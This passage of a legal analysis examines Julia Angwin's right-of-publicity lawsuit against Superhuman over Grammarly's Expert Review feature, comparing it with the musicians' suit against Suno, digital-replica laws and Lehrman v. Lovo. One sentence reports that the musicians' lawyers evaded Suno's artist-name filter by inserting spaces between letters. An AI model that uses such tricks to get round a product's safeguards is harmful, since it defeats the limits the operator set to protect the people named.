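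Superhuman bought GPTZero while still facing Angwin's lawsuit. Nichols (2026), in *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero*, reported on 24 June that the two companies wanted to build the internet's "authenticity layer". GPTZero had offered to pay Fenlon to help build an AI reviewer under his name, so Superhuman may have bought the beginnings of a version of Expert Review based on experts' consent. It is unclear whether GPTZero went ahead with that project.

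### What Angwin is suing for

The *Class Action Complaint* is 18 pages long. Angwin brings four claims in it, all for herself and the proposed class:

1. Misappropriation of identity under California's common law, which is the version of the right of publicity that judges developed.
2. Violation of section 3344 of California's Civil Code, which prohibits knowingly using a person's name on products, or to advertise or sell them, without prior consent.
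3. Violation of sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. Section 50 makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name for advertising or trade without written consent, and section 51 allows the person to sue.
4. Unjust enrichment, pleaded as an alternative to the other three.

Angwin asks the court to declare that Superhuman broke the law and to order it to stop. She also wants damages, the money the company made from the names, legal fees and interest, and she has demanded a jury trial.

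Angwin's request for an injunction is less urgent now that Superhuman has voluntarily shut down the feature, but a court can still grant one if the conduct might resume. Superhuman has said it is redesigning the feature, which gives Angwin some reason to want a binding order. The company can respond that its plans now depend on the experts' agreement.

In the complaint, Angwin's lawyers write that Grammarly's users "got helpful feedback from acclaimed writers", and that the "one big problem" was the lack of permission. But LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) quotes Angwin as saying that the edits attributed to her "were making the sentences worse, more complex". The lawyers may have been describing the tool as Grammarly presented it, or they may have been sarcastic. Her claims do not depend on the advice being bad, because on her reading of the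 law Superhuman needed her consent regardless of the advice's quality.

Her lawyers allege that Grammarly analysed her published work to generate advice. That could have been the start of a copyright claim, but they cite it to support her complaint about the use of her name. They do not plead copyright infringement, defamation or false endorsement.

Angwin's lawyers have not explained why they left out copyright, defamation and false endorsement claims, but there are sensible reasons to do so. A copyright claim would raise difficult questions about what the underlying models, which other companies built, had copied and whether the law allowed it. A defamation claim might require a court to examine what the tool had produced under each person's name and whether it was damaging. A false endorsement claim would probably depend on whether users were confused, which would give Superhuman's disclaimers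 more weight. The claims Angwin did bring let her concentrate on facts that are similar for everyone in the group, namely that the company used their names in a commercial product without asking. Her lawyers could still seek to add other claims later.

### The case since March 2026

Little is publicly visible after the filing. The most recent record to have surfaced is Law360's page for the case, as it stood on 8 June 2026. It lists the case, which is before Judge Koeltl, under "Civil Rights: Other", probably because the New York statute is part of the state's Civil Rights Law. The only coverage listed there was a report of the original complaint on 11 March.

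Searches of the web and legal news up to December 2026 found no answer from Superhuman, motion to dismiss, amended complaint, ruling, transfer or settlement. There may still have been filings, because Law360's page on the case lists news stories and routine filings often get no coverage. The court's docket, available through the federal courts' paid records system, would show them.

Given the ordinary deadlines, there has probably been some activity in the case. A plaintiff normally has 90 days to serve a complaint. The defendant then has 21 days to respond, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request if it agrees to waive formal service. Superhuman's response would have been due by the summer of 2026 unless the court extended the time, which is common, particularly when the parties are negotiating. Since Mehrotra promised to "strongly defend" against the claims, a motion to dismiss would be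 the obvious first step.

Angwin still appears to be the only named plaintiff. The suit is on behalf of hundreds of authors who have not themselves gone to court, although the Authors Guild's headline was *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*. Angwin told her readers that her lawyers hoped to obtain a list of the experts in discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents from the other. Mehrotra expected such a request, but said only "We'll see" when Patel asked whether the company could provide the list.

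## Attribution, impersonation and imitation of a writer's style

Mehrotra's defence of Expert Review on The Verge's podcast depends on a distinction between crediting people and impersonating them. Even if he is right that the tool impersonated nobody, Superhuman could still lose, because Angwin is suing over the use of her name to sell a product.

### Four uses of a name

Attribution means naming the person whose work or idea one is using. A food magazine that prints Rosa Marino's sourdough method attributes the method by crediting her. If she has never used that method, the magazine has misattributed it, even if it sincerely believed the method was hers.

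Impersonating someone means presenting words or acts as theirs when they are not. A stranger who emails Marino's neighbours in her name to take bread orders is impersonating her.

False endorsement, the trademark claim that Angwin did not bring, can happen without attribution or impersonation. If the bakery hung a large photograph of Marino behind the counter, customers might assume she approved of the bread, even though the bakery had not credited her with anything or pretended to be her.

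Plain commercial use of a name is what the bakery does when it sells "Rosa Marino's Sourdough", whether or not any customer is fooled.

A single label can do several of these things at once, but they have different remedies. A clear enough notice can prevent impersonation and false endorsement, because both depend on misleading people, but it doesn't substitute for Marino's permission.

### The case for "inspired by"

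Mehrotra made his argument in pieces over the course of a tense interview. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Each suggestion drew on a specific published work by a specific person.
2. Anyone who uses another person's work should give them credit.
3. Giving credit requires using the person's name.
4. The tool said that the work had "inspired" the suggestion, and linked to it.
5. The tool therefore credited the experts and did not impersonate them.

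He described credit as part of "a human contract" on which the internet runs. People who publish online hope that others will use their material, link to it and name them. Many AI products use people's work without naming them, so in his view Grammarly had behaved better than most. His argument has some merit, since writers often complain that chatbots use their articles without linking to them.

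Patel mainly objected to the first premise. People deserve credit for things they have said, and he had never said anything like the headline advice that appeared under his name. He argued that none of his work led to it either. "You just made something up and put my name on it," he told Mehrotra. If he is right, Grammarly had no duty to credit him, because it had not borrowed an idea from him.

Mehrotra could reply that one work can inspire another without being quoted in it, as a novel can inspire a song that uses none of its words. But in that loose sense "inspired by" tells the user very little, and it is doubtful that the tool met even this standard. Parker Molloy, in *Sloppelgängers* (2026), reports that the author Benjamin Dreyer gave the tool lorem ipsum, the meaningless filler text that designers use, and still got writing tips attributed to Stephen King. The tips might have come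 from King's books, but it is hard to see what in the filler could have made his advice relevant.

Attribution is also technically difficult because a language model does not normally record which training texts shaped a particular sentence. Grammarly's software may have looked up *Bad Blood* and given the model passages to work from, in which case the credit to Carreyrou had some basis. Otherwise, the model probably generated the credit as it did the advice, by producing plausible text. Mehrotra described the model as taking a person's "most interesting works" and using them to give feedback, which fits either possibility.

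The second premise is sound as a rule of good manners, but it places a duty on the borrower without entitling them to use the other person's name wherever that would be useful. A student has to cite the books she relied on, but she can't list their authors as co-authors of her essay. Credit is also supposed to benefit the person credited. Patel said that invented advice did not benefit him and might detract from what he could offer people himself.

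Credit usually requires a name, but where the name appears matters because readers understand a byline very differently from a footnote. Grammarly put Carreyrou's name at the top of the comment and his book behind a click. It could instead have given the advice as its own and mentioned the book in a note underneath.

The conclusion also leaves out the possibility that Expert Review neither impersonated Patel nor credited him properly. It could have misattributed advice to him while telling users, somewhere on the screen, that he was not involved.

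Mehrotra's best reply was that people constantly read someone's work and say what they think the person meant or would advise, often wrongly. He told Patel that one could build a whole show on this. A YouTuber who likes Marques Brownlee, a popular technology reviewer, might guess what Brownlee would say about a new phone. If people don't need permission to do this, it is fair to ask why software would.

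Patel answered that when he comments on someone's work, the idea is clearly his own. Mehrotra said the same was true of Expert Review, because users were told that the tool had developed the suggestion itself. The two men nearly agreed that the test is whether the audience can tell whose idea it is, but they disagreed about whether the tool passed.

Patel has the stronger argument in this exchange, because the only name on an Expert Review comment was the expert's. A columnist who guesses what Patel would say about a headline might be no more accurate than a model, but the columnist signs the column, and readers who find the guess silly will blame the columnist. The label "Grammarly's guess at what Nilay Patel might say" would have been more honest, though clumsier and much less attractive to customers, and it still would have used his name without asking him.

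### Why ruling out impersonation is not enough

Patel, a former copyright lawyer, noticed that Mehrotra kept answering the wrong charge. He pointed out that Angwin had sued under laws against using people's names commercially without their consent, and said he hadn't seen Mehrotra address that anywhere. Molloy makes the same criticism, writing that Mehrotra was answering a question about impersonation "that nobody asked".

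That is a little unfair to Mehrotra, because people were accusing Superhuman of impersonation, even though Angwin's legal claims don't depend on that accusation. The Verge published the interview under a headline saying that his company had "impersonated" Patel, and Angwin had publicly called the tool an "imposter version" of her expertise.

If Mehrotra could prove that every user understood that Angwin had played no part in the advice, that would rule out impersonation, and it would probably have defeated a false endorsement claim if she had brought one. But it would not settle any of the four elements of her common-law claim in California. At most it would weaken one of her two theories of injury, since users who knew she wasn't involved would have less reason to blame her for bad advice. It would not affect her claim to a lost fee.

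Mehrotra eventually gave a more relevant answer. He left the legal details to the court but said the tool had not used anyone's name "in any way that was beyond attributing the source". This amounts to arguing that crediting someone is not a commercial use of their name, even in a product that people pay for. If a court accepted that argument, Superhuman would have a defense against Angwin's claims.

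He also warned that treating every reference to a person's work as a use of their name would "break the internet", and Patel's business too, since Patel had discussed him on a show the previous week. Patel replied that The Verge asks its guests to sign a release before it uses clips of them. This doesn't really answer Mehrotra's objection, because Patel hadn't needed a release to discuss him before he came on the show.

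But Angwin can win without such a sweeping rule. A court could find that journalists are free to discuss Mehrotra and scholars are free to cite Angwin, but that Grammarly still needed her consent to sell machine-written comments under her name. Molloy goes further and says that this principle is already settled. Molloy is right about a name on a loaf of bread, but the law is less clear when the name appears inside software.

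### From quoting King to speaking as King

A magazine critic who quotes Stephen King's advice to avoid adverbs and credits him is attributing it in the ordinary way. The words are King's, and readers can look them up. The magazine makes money from the review, but that does not make the quotation a product with King's name on it.

Suppose a writing teacher publishes a handbook of lessons drawn from King's novels. King may never have stated these lessons and may disagree with some of them, and his name on the cover helps to sell the book. Few people would say the teacher needed King's permission, so this is probably the best comparison for Mehrotra. However, the handbook is about King, and the cover identifies the teacher as the person responsible for the lessons. If the publisher printed "STEPHEN KING" in enormous letters and the teacher's name in tiny ones, buyers might think King had written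 or approved the book.

When a user asks a chatbot to edit a draft the way Casey Newton would, the user has chosen the name and knows that a machine is answering. The chatbot's maker is paid for a general-purpose tool that it does not market under Newton's name. The maker is still involved in the imitation, because it built a system that responds to his name and it benefits when the result pleases the user.

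With Expert Review, the user pressed a button to get feedback and the software supplied the experts' names. Grammarly presented the experts as a reason to value the advice, and gave paying customers more of it. The imitation may well have been worse than what a good chatbot would produce on request, but the commercial use of the name was much clearer. However, if the "Choose Experts" button worked as the product page described, a user who typed in a name was closer to prompting a chatbot, although Grammarly was still advertising the option.

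A chatbot that speaks as Stephen King in the first person, telling the user "I'd cut that adverb", comes closest to impersonation. But a user who asked for the role-play knows that King isn't speaking, while a stranger who finds the chatbot on an unlabelled website may not. If King had agreed to the chatbot, approved its answers and taken a share of the revenue, he would have nothing to sue over. Such a chatbot would wrong him less than Expert Review did, even though it would imitate him far more closely.

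### How far Expert Review differs from a chatbot

In his original column, Newton wrote that Expert Review was worse than an ordinary chatbot, but that the distinction was "narrower than I'd like it to be". A chatbot can also edit in his style without his permission or any payment to him, and without even a disclaimer in small print. In Newton's view, Grammarly took an ability that every large language model already has and turned it into a paid feature with real people's names attached.

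Mehrotra used the same comparison in the company's defence, saying that people already ask ChatGPT and Claude what someone like Patel would think of their writing, and that this had inspired the team. Molloy calls Mehrotra's description of how the feature worked an "accidental confession", because in it he acknowledges that the models have already taken in writers' work without permission. That is a serious complaint about the companies that train the models, but it does little to show whether Grammarly's labels were acceptable.

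Newton is more bothered by the use of his work that nobody can see. The models appear to have been trained on most of his columns, which now shape answers for people who have never heard of him. The right of publicity can't help him here because it protects his name and identity, not what a model has learned from his prose.

Grammarly could therefore have avoided Angwin's lawsuit by giving users the same advice without names. The writers would have been no better off financially, and by Mehrotra's standard worse off, because they would also have lost the credit. If companies respond to her suit by removing names, some writers may wonder what they have gained. But this is an objection to relying on the right of publicity to settle writers' disputes with AI companies, and Angwin's complaint is narrower, about the use of names. Grammarly evidently thought the names added something, or it would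 have left them out.

### Imitating a style

If Grammarly had instead built a tool that made users' prose sound like Angwin's without mentioning her, she would probably have no claim over the resemblance. American copyright law protects a writer's particular words, but generally not her style.

There are good reasons not to let a writer own a style. Writers learn by imitating each other, and most styles are shared by many people. One comment under Angwin's name was to clarify the "so what" after each finding. Thousands of editors have given the same advice, and it would be absurd for any of them to own it.

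Singers have somewhat more protection than writers. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court applying California law held that Bette Midler could sue over a car commercial in which another singer had deliberately imitated her. The ruling concerned the sound of her voice, which identifies her much as her face does. A writer's "voice" is only a metaphor, and there is no well-established equivalent of the Midler rule for prose. Angwin doesn't need one, because the comments used her name and hardly sounded like her anyway.

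### The musicians' suit against Suno

A lawsuit against Suno, a company whose software produces songs from written prompts, is testing the distinction between using musicians' names and imitating their style. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed the proposed class action in federal court in Boston on 31 August 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, the suit has 17 counts and no copyright claim. The musicians expressly say that they do not own country music, Americana or any other style. They object to the commercial use of their names and identities, and make separate claims over "voiceprints", the measurements that can identify a singer's voice.

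Like Angwin, the musicians invoke California's common-law right of publicity and section 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. They also invoke the laws of many other states.

The musicians' *Class Action Complaint* against Suno calls a name the "retrieval key" to Suno's system. It describes tests in which someone entered only a name. Isbell's name produced an Americana song called "Paper Bell". The name of Guy Forsyth, a Texas blues musician and fellow plaintiff, produced a blues song titled "Guy Forsyth". The complaint argues that since only the name was entered, any resemblance to the musician must come from how Suno designed and trained its model.

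That is a reasonable inference, but some of the resemblances are loose. When the prompt was "Ed Calle", the software returned Latin jazz with a saxophone. Calle is a saxophonist, but so are many other Latin jazz musicians. The title of a song called "Guy Forsyth" also proves little, because the software may have copied it from the prompt. The tests are better evidence that the model connects names with genres than that it has captured what is distinctive about each person.

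Suno says it tries to keep out artists' names. A user who types "taylor swift" sees a message that the company does not reference artists directly, along with substitutes such as "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop". The musicians' lawyers found they could often get past this filter by putting spaces between the letters of the name.

Suno asked the court to dismiss the case on 3 November. Klein (2026) reported in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* that the company argued there is "nothing unlawful" about using a musician's name to describe a sound. Its lawyers compared a prompt to a music producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". They also invoked free speech and noted that Congress has not given artists ownership of a style. They argued that letting musicians sue under state law would create an intellectual property system that rivals copyright.

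The comparison with a producer is fair up to a point, since people do use names as shorthand for a sound and it would be strange to forbid it. But it would help Superhuman less, because a producer who asks for a Jason Isbell vibe does not then put Isbell's name on the record. Suno's users generally type the names themselves, and Suno says it converts them into descriptions. Grammarly's software added and displayed names that the user had not asked for.

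The musicians' case therefore deals more with imitation than Angwin's, which is a more straightforward case about the use of a name. If Suno wins because its users may name an artist to describe a style, her claims would be largely unaffected. A ruling that free speech or copyright law bars this kind of claim altogether would be worse for her, although a Boston judge's decision would not bind the New York court.

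No such ruling has appeared yet. In *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, Houghton (2026) reported that the country group The Chicks and 15 others joined the suit on 24 November, bringing the number of plaintiffs to 20. Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day because the musicians had filed a new complaint, not because she found their claims sound, so the decision was less important than the headline suggests. Suno can presumably file another motion.

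The new complaint also covers the latest version of Suno's model, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. The musicians reply that a record company's licence for a recording does not include the performer's identity. Houghton thinks this could be a serious weakness for AI companies that have signed deals with the big labels. Writers could similarly argue that a publisher that licensed *Bad Blood* to an AI company would not automatically have licensed Carreyrou's name for use on editing advice.

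### Laws against digital replicas

Older publicity laws typically protect a person's name and picture. Some can also apply to newer technology. In 2025, a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue claims under the state's old statute against Lovo, a company they accused of cloning their voices. Legislators have also started to write laws specifically about digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance.

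Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in force since July 2024, is the best-known state example. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Presley's estate and the companies that control his music sued Suno under the act on 6 November 2026, along with copyright claims. The plaintiffs submitted nearly 50 recorded examples. Suno responded that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names.

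The Act would be hard to apply to Expert Review. It made people liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness without authorisation, and for supplying software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised copies of either. But it defines a voice as a sound, so a written comment does not qualify, even one with Angwin's name on it. An older part of Tennessee law, which mainly concerns advertising and selling, also protects names. A Tennessee writer would have a better chance under that law, but she would have to show that using her name inside the product counted as a way of selling it.

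The federal proposal, the NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe), would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. Online platforms would have to take down unlicensed deepfakes (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). There is no sign that Congress had passed it by December 2026.

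The NO FAKES Act probably won't help people in Angwin's position, even if it passes. Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes the bill's subject as "voice and visual likeness", and Expert Review copied neither. The bill falls short of the federal right of publicity that Angwin has called for, and writers would still depend on state law when a company puts their names on advice they never gave.

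## New York's ban on using a name for trade without written consent

Around 1900 Abigail Roberson, a young woman from Rochester, New York, discovered that a milling company was using her portrait to advertise its flour without asking her. The company had ordered about 25,000 prints headed "Flour of the Family", and shops and saloons displayed them. She sued, but in 1902 the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled against her four to three. The majority remarked that some people would have taken the use of their picture as a compliment. It found no right of privacy in New York's judge-made law and left it to the legislature to create one.

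The public took Roberson's side. *A Historical Retrospective on New York’s Right of Publicity Law*, by the lawyers Edward Rosenthal and Barry Werbin, describes an outcry that included a *New York Times* editorial. In 1903 the legislature banned using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The *Class Action Complaint* mistakenly dates the law to 1909, when the state reorganised its statutes and the ban became sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law, but this doesn't affect Angwin's claim.

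The Roberson case still matters because New York's courts never reversed it. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *New York Right of Publicity Law*, the state has no separate common-law right of publicity. Angwin therefore has to base her New York claim on the words of the statute, not on a broader principle. But the legislature wrote the law with someone who wasn't famous in mind, so an obscure academic in Expert Review has the same protection as Stephen King.

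### What Angwin must show

A recent ruling on AI voice clones, Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, comes from the federal court where Angwin sued. It lists four elements of a section 51 claim:

1. the defendant used the plaintiff's name, portrait, picture or voice;
2. the use took place within New York State;
3. the use was for purposes of advertising or trade;
4. the plaintiff had not consented in writing.

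The current statute also covers a person's "likeness".

Angwin should have no difficulty proving that Expert Review used her name, since it displayed the name in full and the biography clearly identified her. People whom a company has evoked without naming them have much more difficulty winning. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York* recounts that when the bandleader Guy Lombardo objected to the imitation of his style in the 1970s, a New York appeals court held that sections 50 and 51 did not cover it.

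Superhuman probably also used Angwin's name within New York. Her lawyers say that the company has an office in New York City and provided Expert Review to thousands of people in the court's district, which includes Manhattan. In the voice-clone case, it was enough at this stage for the plaintiffs to allege that many customers were in New York and that the company had not excluded the state from its online marketing. But Angwin will eventually have to show that her own name appeared on a screen in New York. She saw the comments in screenshots and videos from a friend, so the friend's location may matter. Superhuman's logs should contain better evidence. The same requirement could exclude a little-known scholar whose name appeared only once, to a student in Ohio.

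Superhuman has never suggested that it had written consent from anyone. An expert's spoken agreement would not satisfy the statute.

### A name that is part of the product

The parties are most likely to disagree about "advertising or trade". The statute doesn't define either term, and New York courts give them their ordinary meanings. In the cases Oetken quotes, a use is for advertising if it is part of an advertisement or a solicitation to buy a particular product, and for trade if it "would draw trade to the firm".

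Angwin has little evidence of advertising. Grammarly's press release for Expert Review did not mention real people, and her lawyers don't identify an advertisement that used her name. They could argue that the feature was itself an advertisement, because free users got up to five suggestions a day and had to pay for more. A comment with Angwin's name on it would then be a free sample.

Trade is the broader term and can cover a name that customers see only once they are using the product. But it can't cover every name inside every product, because then selling a history book would require consent from the people named in it. If the bakery prints "Rosa Marino's Sourdough" on a loaf, her name helps to sell bread that would taste the same without it. If the bakery also sells a printed guide to the town's home bakers, with an entry on Marino, her name is part of the information customers are buying.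 Few people would think the guide needed her permission.

*Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) describes the issue in Angwin's case as an identity that "becomes part of what is being sold". In *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, Schneider asks when a reference to someone's expertise stops being informational and becomes commercial. Superhuman's best answer is that Expert Review was like the guide, because it told users about writers whose ideas were relevant to their drafts. Angwin can reply that it was like the loaf, because "Sharpen the opening" is the same advice with or without her name.

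Angwin has the stronger argument, at least for the short comments. Users learned almost nothing from her name about how to sharpen an opening, but it gave them a reason to take the suggestion seriously. Superhuman's argument is stronger for the longer suggestions that credited and linked to a particular book, because users might have then read the book, but it is weakened by the fact that the links didn't work reliably.

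Section 51 also has an exception that might seem to help Superhuman. The law does not prevent the use of an author's name in connection with literary works that she has sold under that name. A bookshop can therefore put John Carreyrou's name in its window to sell *Bad Blood*. In *Shaw v. Time-Life Records*, the Court of Appeals applied the exception to a record company that had used the bandleader Artie Shaw's name to sell new recordings of his arrangements by other musicians, and Shaw lost his Civil Rights Law claims.

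Superhuman could argue that a suggestion "inspired by" *Bad Blood* is likewise connected with Carreyrou's work. But Time-Life was selling arrangements that Shaw had created and released under his name. Carreyrou never published the advice about chalk dust, so a court would have to read the exception much more broadly to cover it.

### News, passing mentions and hidden names

Courts have narrowed the statute to keep it from interfering with publishing. Rosenthal and Werbin say the areas where courts have done this include news reporting, matters of public interest, art, film and parody. Seeking profit does not by itself make a use commercial under the statute, because newspapers and film studios also seek profit.

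*Finger v. Omni Publications* (1990) is a leading case on newsworthiness. The magazine *Omni* illustrated an article about caffeine, sperm and in vitro fertilisation with a photograph of a couple and their six children. The family had not consented, and none of the children had been conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The Court of Appeals ruled for the magazine because fertility was a matter of public interest, a large family had a real relationship to it, and the article was not an advertisement in disguise. Angwin's lawyers quote the case on the purpose of section 50 but do not mention that the family lost.

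A private comment on one customer's draft is hard to see as news, because Superhuman was selling editing help, not reporting on Angwin or telling the public about her work. If an Expert Review comment did count as news, *Finger* would weaken Angwin's case, since a privacy reporter is at least as closely connected to a draft about hospital websites as the Finger family was to caffeine.

Another Court of Appeals case suggests that made-up material gets less protection. In the 1960s the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn sued over an unauthorised biography for young readers that contained invented dialogue and incidents. The court upheld his claim under section 51, although an accurate biography would not have needed his permission. Angwin could argue that the editing advice was also invented. Superhuman would answer that Spahn's biographer presented fiction as fact, while Expert Review told users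 that its suggestions were only "inspired by" the experts. This argument also has a constitutional version, which doesn't depend on how New York courts read the statute.

Courts also excuse incidental uses, in which the name or picture plays too small a part to matter. In *Damron v. Doubleday, Doran* (1928), a man lost his suit over a single appearance of his name in a long novel. In a 1991 case, a woman who was visible for a few seconds in the opening of the film *Sea of Love* lost for the same reason. The publisher and the studio could not have expected either plaintiff to attract an audience.

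A judge would normally look at how the work used Angwin's name, not at how many people saw it. Expert Review put a name at the head of each comment and was built around such names, which is quite different from mentioning someone in one line of a novel. Superhuman might still point out that Angwin was one of hundreds of experts in what Mehrotra called "a fairly buried feature", and very few people probably subscribed because of her.

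Plaintiffs have a harder case when customers never see the name. Abrams (2022), in *In re Hearst Communications State Right of Publicity Statute Cases*, dismissed a proposed class action by 20 magazine subscribers. They complained that Hearst, the publisher of *Cosmopolitan* and *Esquire*, had sold lists containing their names and addresses without asking them. Abrams reasoned that publicity laws apply when someone's identity helps to promote a separate product, whereas here the names were the product. Hearst never made them public, and buyers did not know which names were on a list before they got it, so no single name could have influenced a sale.

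The case has limited authority in Angwin's suit. Judge Abrams sits in the same court as Judge Koeltl, but one judge's rulings there do not bind another. She was also interpreting the laws of eight other states and Puerto Rico, not New York's. Most of those laws prohibit the use of a name "on or in" products, a phrase that does not appear in New York's sections 50 and 51.

Superhuman can still use some of her reasoning. Someone who paid $12 for Grammarly Pro probably did not know that Angwin would appear in the margin, just as Hearst's customers did not know whose names they were buying. However, Grammarly showed the names to its users, and many of them could decide each month whether to keep paying, so a subscriber impressed by the experts in September had a reason to renew in October. The writing advice is also separate from Angwin's identity, whereas the names were part of what Hearst sold.

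Abrams also had to distinguish a case with the opposite outcome. Clearview AI had collected about three billion images of faces from public websites and sold access to a searchable database. A federal judge in Illinois allowed claims under New York, California and Virginia law to proceed, even though the company was not using the faces in advertising. Hearst admitted that this decision was arguably in tension with one of the rulings Hearst relied on. If the Illinois judge was right about New York law, Angwin would not need to prove that her name promoted a separate product.

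### Whether a disclaimer helps

As with California's common-law right, confusion is not an element of a section 51 claim. Grammarly's disclaimer of affiliation and endorsement therefore does not defeat this claim, even if every user read it.

In the version preserved on Language Log, the disclaimer also described references to experts as "for informational purposes only". Superhuman's lawyers may rely on this phrase because it is close to what the company needs to establish about trade. But calling a use informational doesn't make it so, and a judge would look at how the names were used on the screen. Clear wording beside each comment might help Superhuman a little by making the name look more like a reference to further reading. A notice on a support page would hardly affect how the comments worked.

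Confusion is irrelevant under the statute, which can also hurt plaintiffs. The Finger family lost even though the photograph in *Omni* could have misled readers about how the children were conceived.

### The voice actors' case against Lovo

*Lehrman v. Lovo* is probably the most useful precedent for Angwin. In 2019 and 2020, anonymous customers on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, hired New York voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage to record scripts. Lehrman's customer said the recordings were for academic research, and Sage's said they were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. Lehrman earned $1,200 and Sage earned $400.

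The actors say that the customers worked for Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software, and that one was a co-founder. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast episode whose narration sounded just like Lehrman. They traced it to Lovo, which was offering clones of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". Lovo told the actors that the voices were unpopular and that it had removed them. The actors dispute this and say that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice.

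They sued in May 2024, and Lovo asked the court to dismiss everything. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. On 10 July 2025 Oetken ruled as follows:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survived | A digital clone can count as a person's voice, and Lovo used the clones to attract business |
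| Breach of contract | Survived | Lovo's agents had agreed in writing to limits on how it could use the recordings |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised its customers full commercial rights that it may not have had |
| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo played part of it in promotional material |
| Copyright, for training the AI model | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The actors had not explained what training involves or how it infringed their rights |
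| Copyright, for the clones' output | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover new sounds that imitate it |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices worked mainly as a service, not as a sign of who supplied it, and Lovo openly sold them as clones |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and identified no loss that fraud law compensates |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces such claims |

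Lovo argued against the Civil Rights Law claim by pointing to a newer New York law that expressly covers digital replicas of dead performers. Lovo said this implied that the older law did not cover replicas of the living. Oetken rejected the argument. The Court of Appeals had already accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait", in a case about a video game character that the actress Lindsay Lohan said resembled her, so the legislature had no need to add replicas to the older law. Oetken also thought that excluding replicas of the living would let companies take people's identities "without restraint".

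Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late. Plaintiffs have one year from first publication to sue under section 51, and Lovo had used the voices well before May 2023. But a new publication restarts the one-year period, and Oetken found it plausible that the software republished the voices by continually producing new clips. Angwin doesn't need this argument for her own claim, because she sued less than seven months after Expert Review came out.

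Oetken let the surviving claims go ahead but did not decide whether Lovo had broken the law. He gave the actors 14 days to say whether they would amend their claim about training, and he ordered Lovo to answer the rest.

In some respects Angwin's claim is easier than the actors'. They had to persuade the judge that a cloned voice counts as a voice and that listeners would recognise it under an invented name. The statute has covered names since 1903, and Grammarly used the experts' real names. Superhuman also can't defend itself by saying that a machine wrote the comments, because liability depends on whose name the company used and for what purpose.

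The ruling helps Angwin less on trade. Lovo had put the cloned voices in tutorials, promotional articles and a presentation to investors, and Oetken relied on this material when he found that the company had used the voices to win and keep subscribers. Angwin's lawyers describe only uses of her name inside the product. They can, however, point to Oetken's remark that Lovo wanted to keep its existing customers, a motive that would fit a feature for paying users.

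Lovo also didn't claim that its use of the voices was newsworthy or otherwise in the public interest, so Oetken didn't have to decide how such a defence would apply to an AI product. Superhuman almost certainly will raise that defence. Mehrotra has said all along that Expert Review was attributing ideas to their sources, whereas it would be hard to argue that a voice clone called Kyle Snow gives credit to Paul Lehrman. The ruling suggests that Angwin's New York claim has a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence that she would win at trial.

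### Writers who had died

Section 50 protects "any living person", so it does not cover Carl Sagan or bell hooks. The same limit applied when Babe Ruth's daughters sued over a calendar with photographs of their father, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1990. New York had no right of publicity for the dead until 2020, when it enacted section 50-f of the Civil Rights Law, as Herrick's *New York Enacts New Post-Mortem Publicity Rights Law* (2020) explains.

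The newer law lets heirs and others who hold the rights sue over the commercial use of a dead person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness (Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) gives a summary). But it has several restrictions:

- The person must have had their permanent home in New York when they died, and their name or likeness must have had commercial value then or because of the death, according to the definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*.
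- The right lasts for 40 years and covers only people who died on or after 29 May 2021. The law professor Tyler Ochoa, in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, calls the second limit a "catch" in a part of the act that does not appear in the published code.
- Whoever holds the rights must register with the state, and they have no claim over uses before they did so, as LexBlog notes.

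Five of the six dead people listed earlier died before May 2021. The sixth, hooks, died that December, but she lived in Kentucky, so none of the six appears to qualify. Wired also found recently deceased professors in Expert Review, and one of them might have been a New Yorker with a commercially valuable name. That professor's family would still have needed to register before Superhuman shut the feature down in March 2026, and few professors' families would have thought to do so.

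Section 50-f's separate rules on digital replicas, which the legislature has since expanded, do not require registration. They protect dead actors, singers, dancers and musicians, so they wouldn't cover a scholar's name on a written comment.

### The fallback claim

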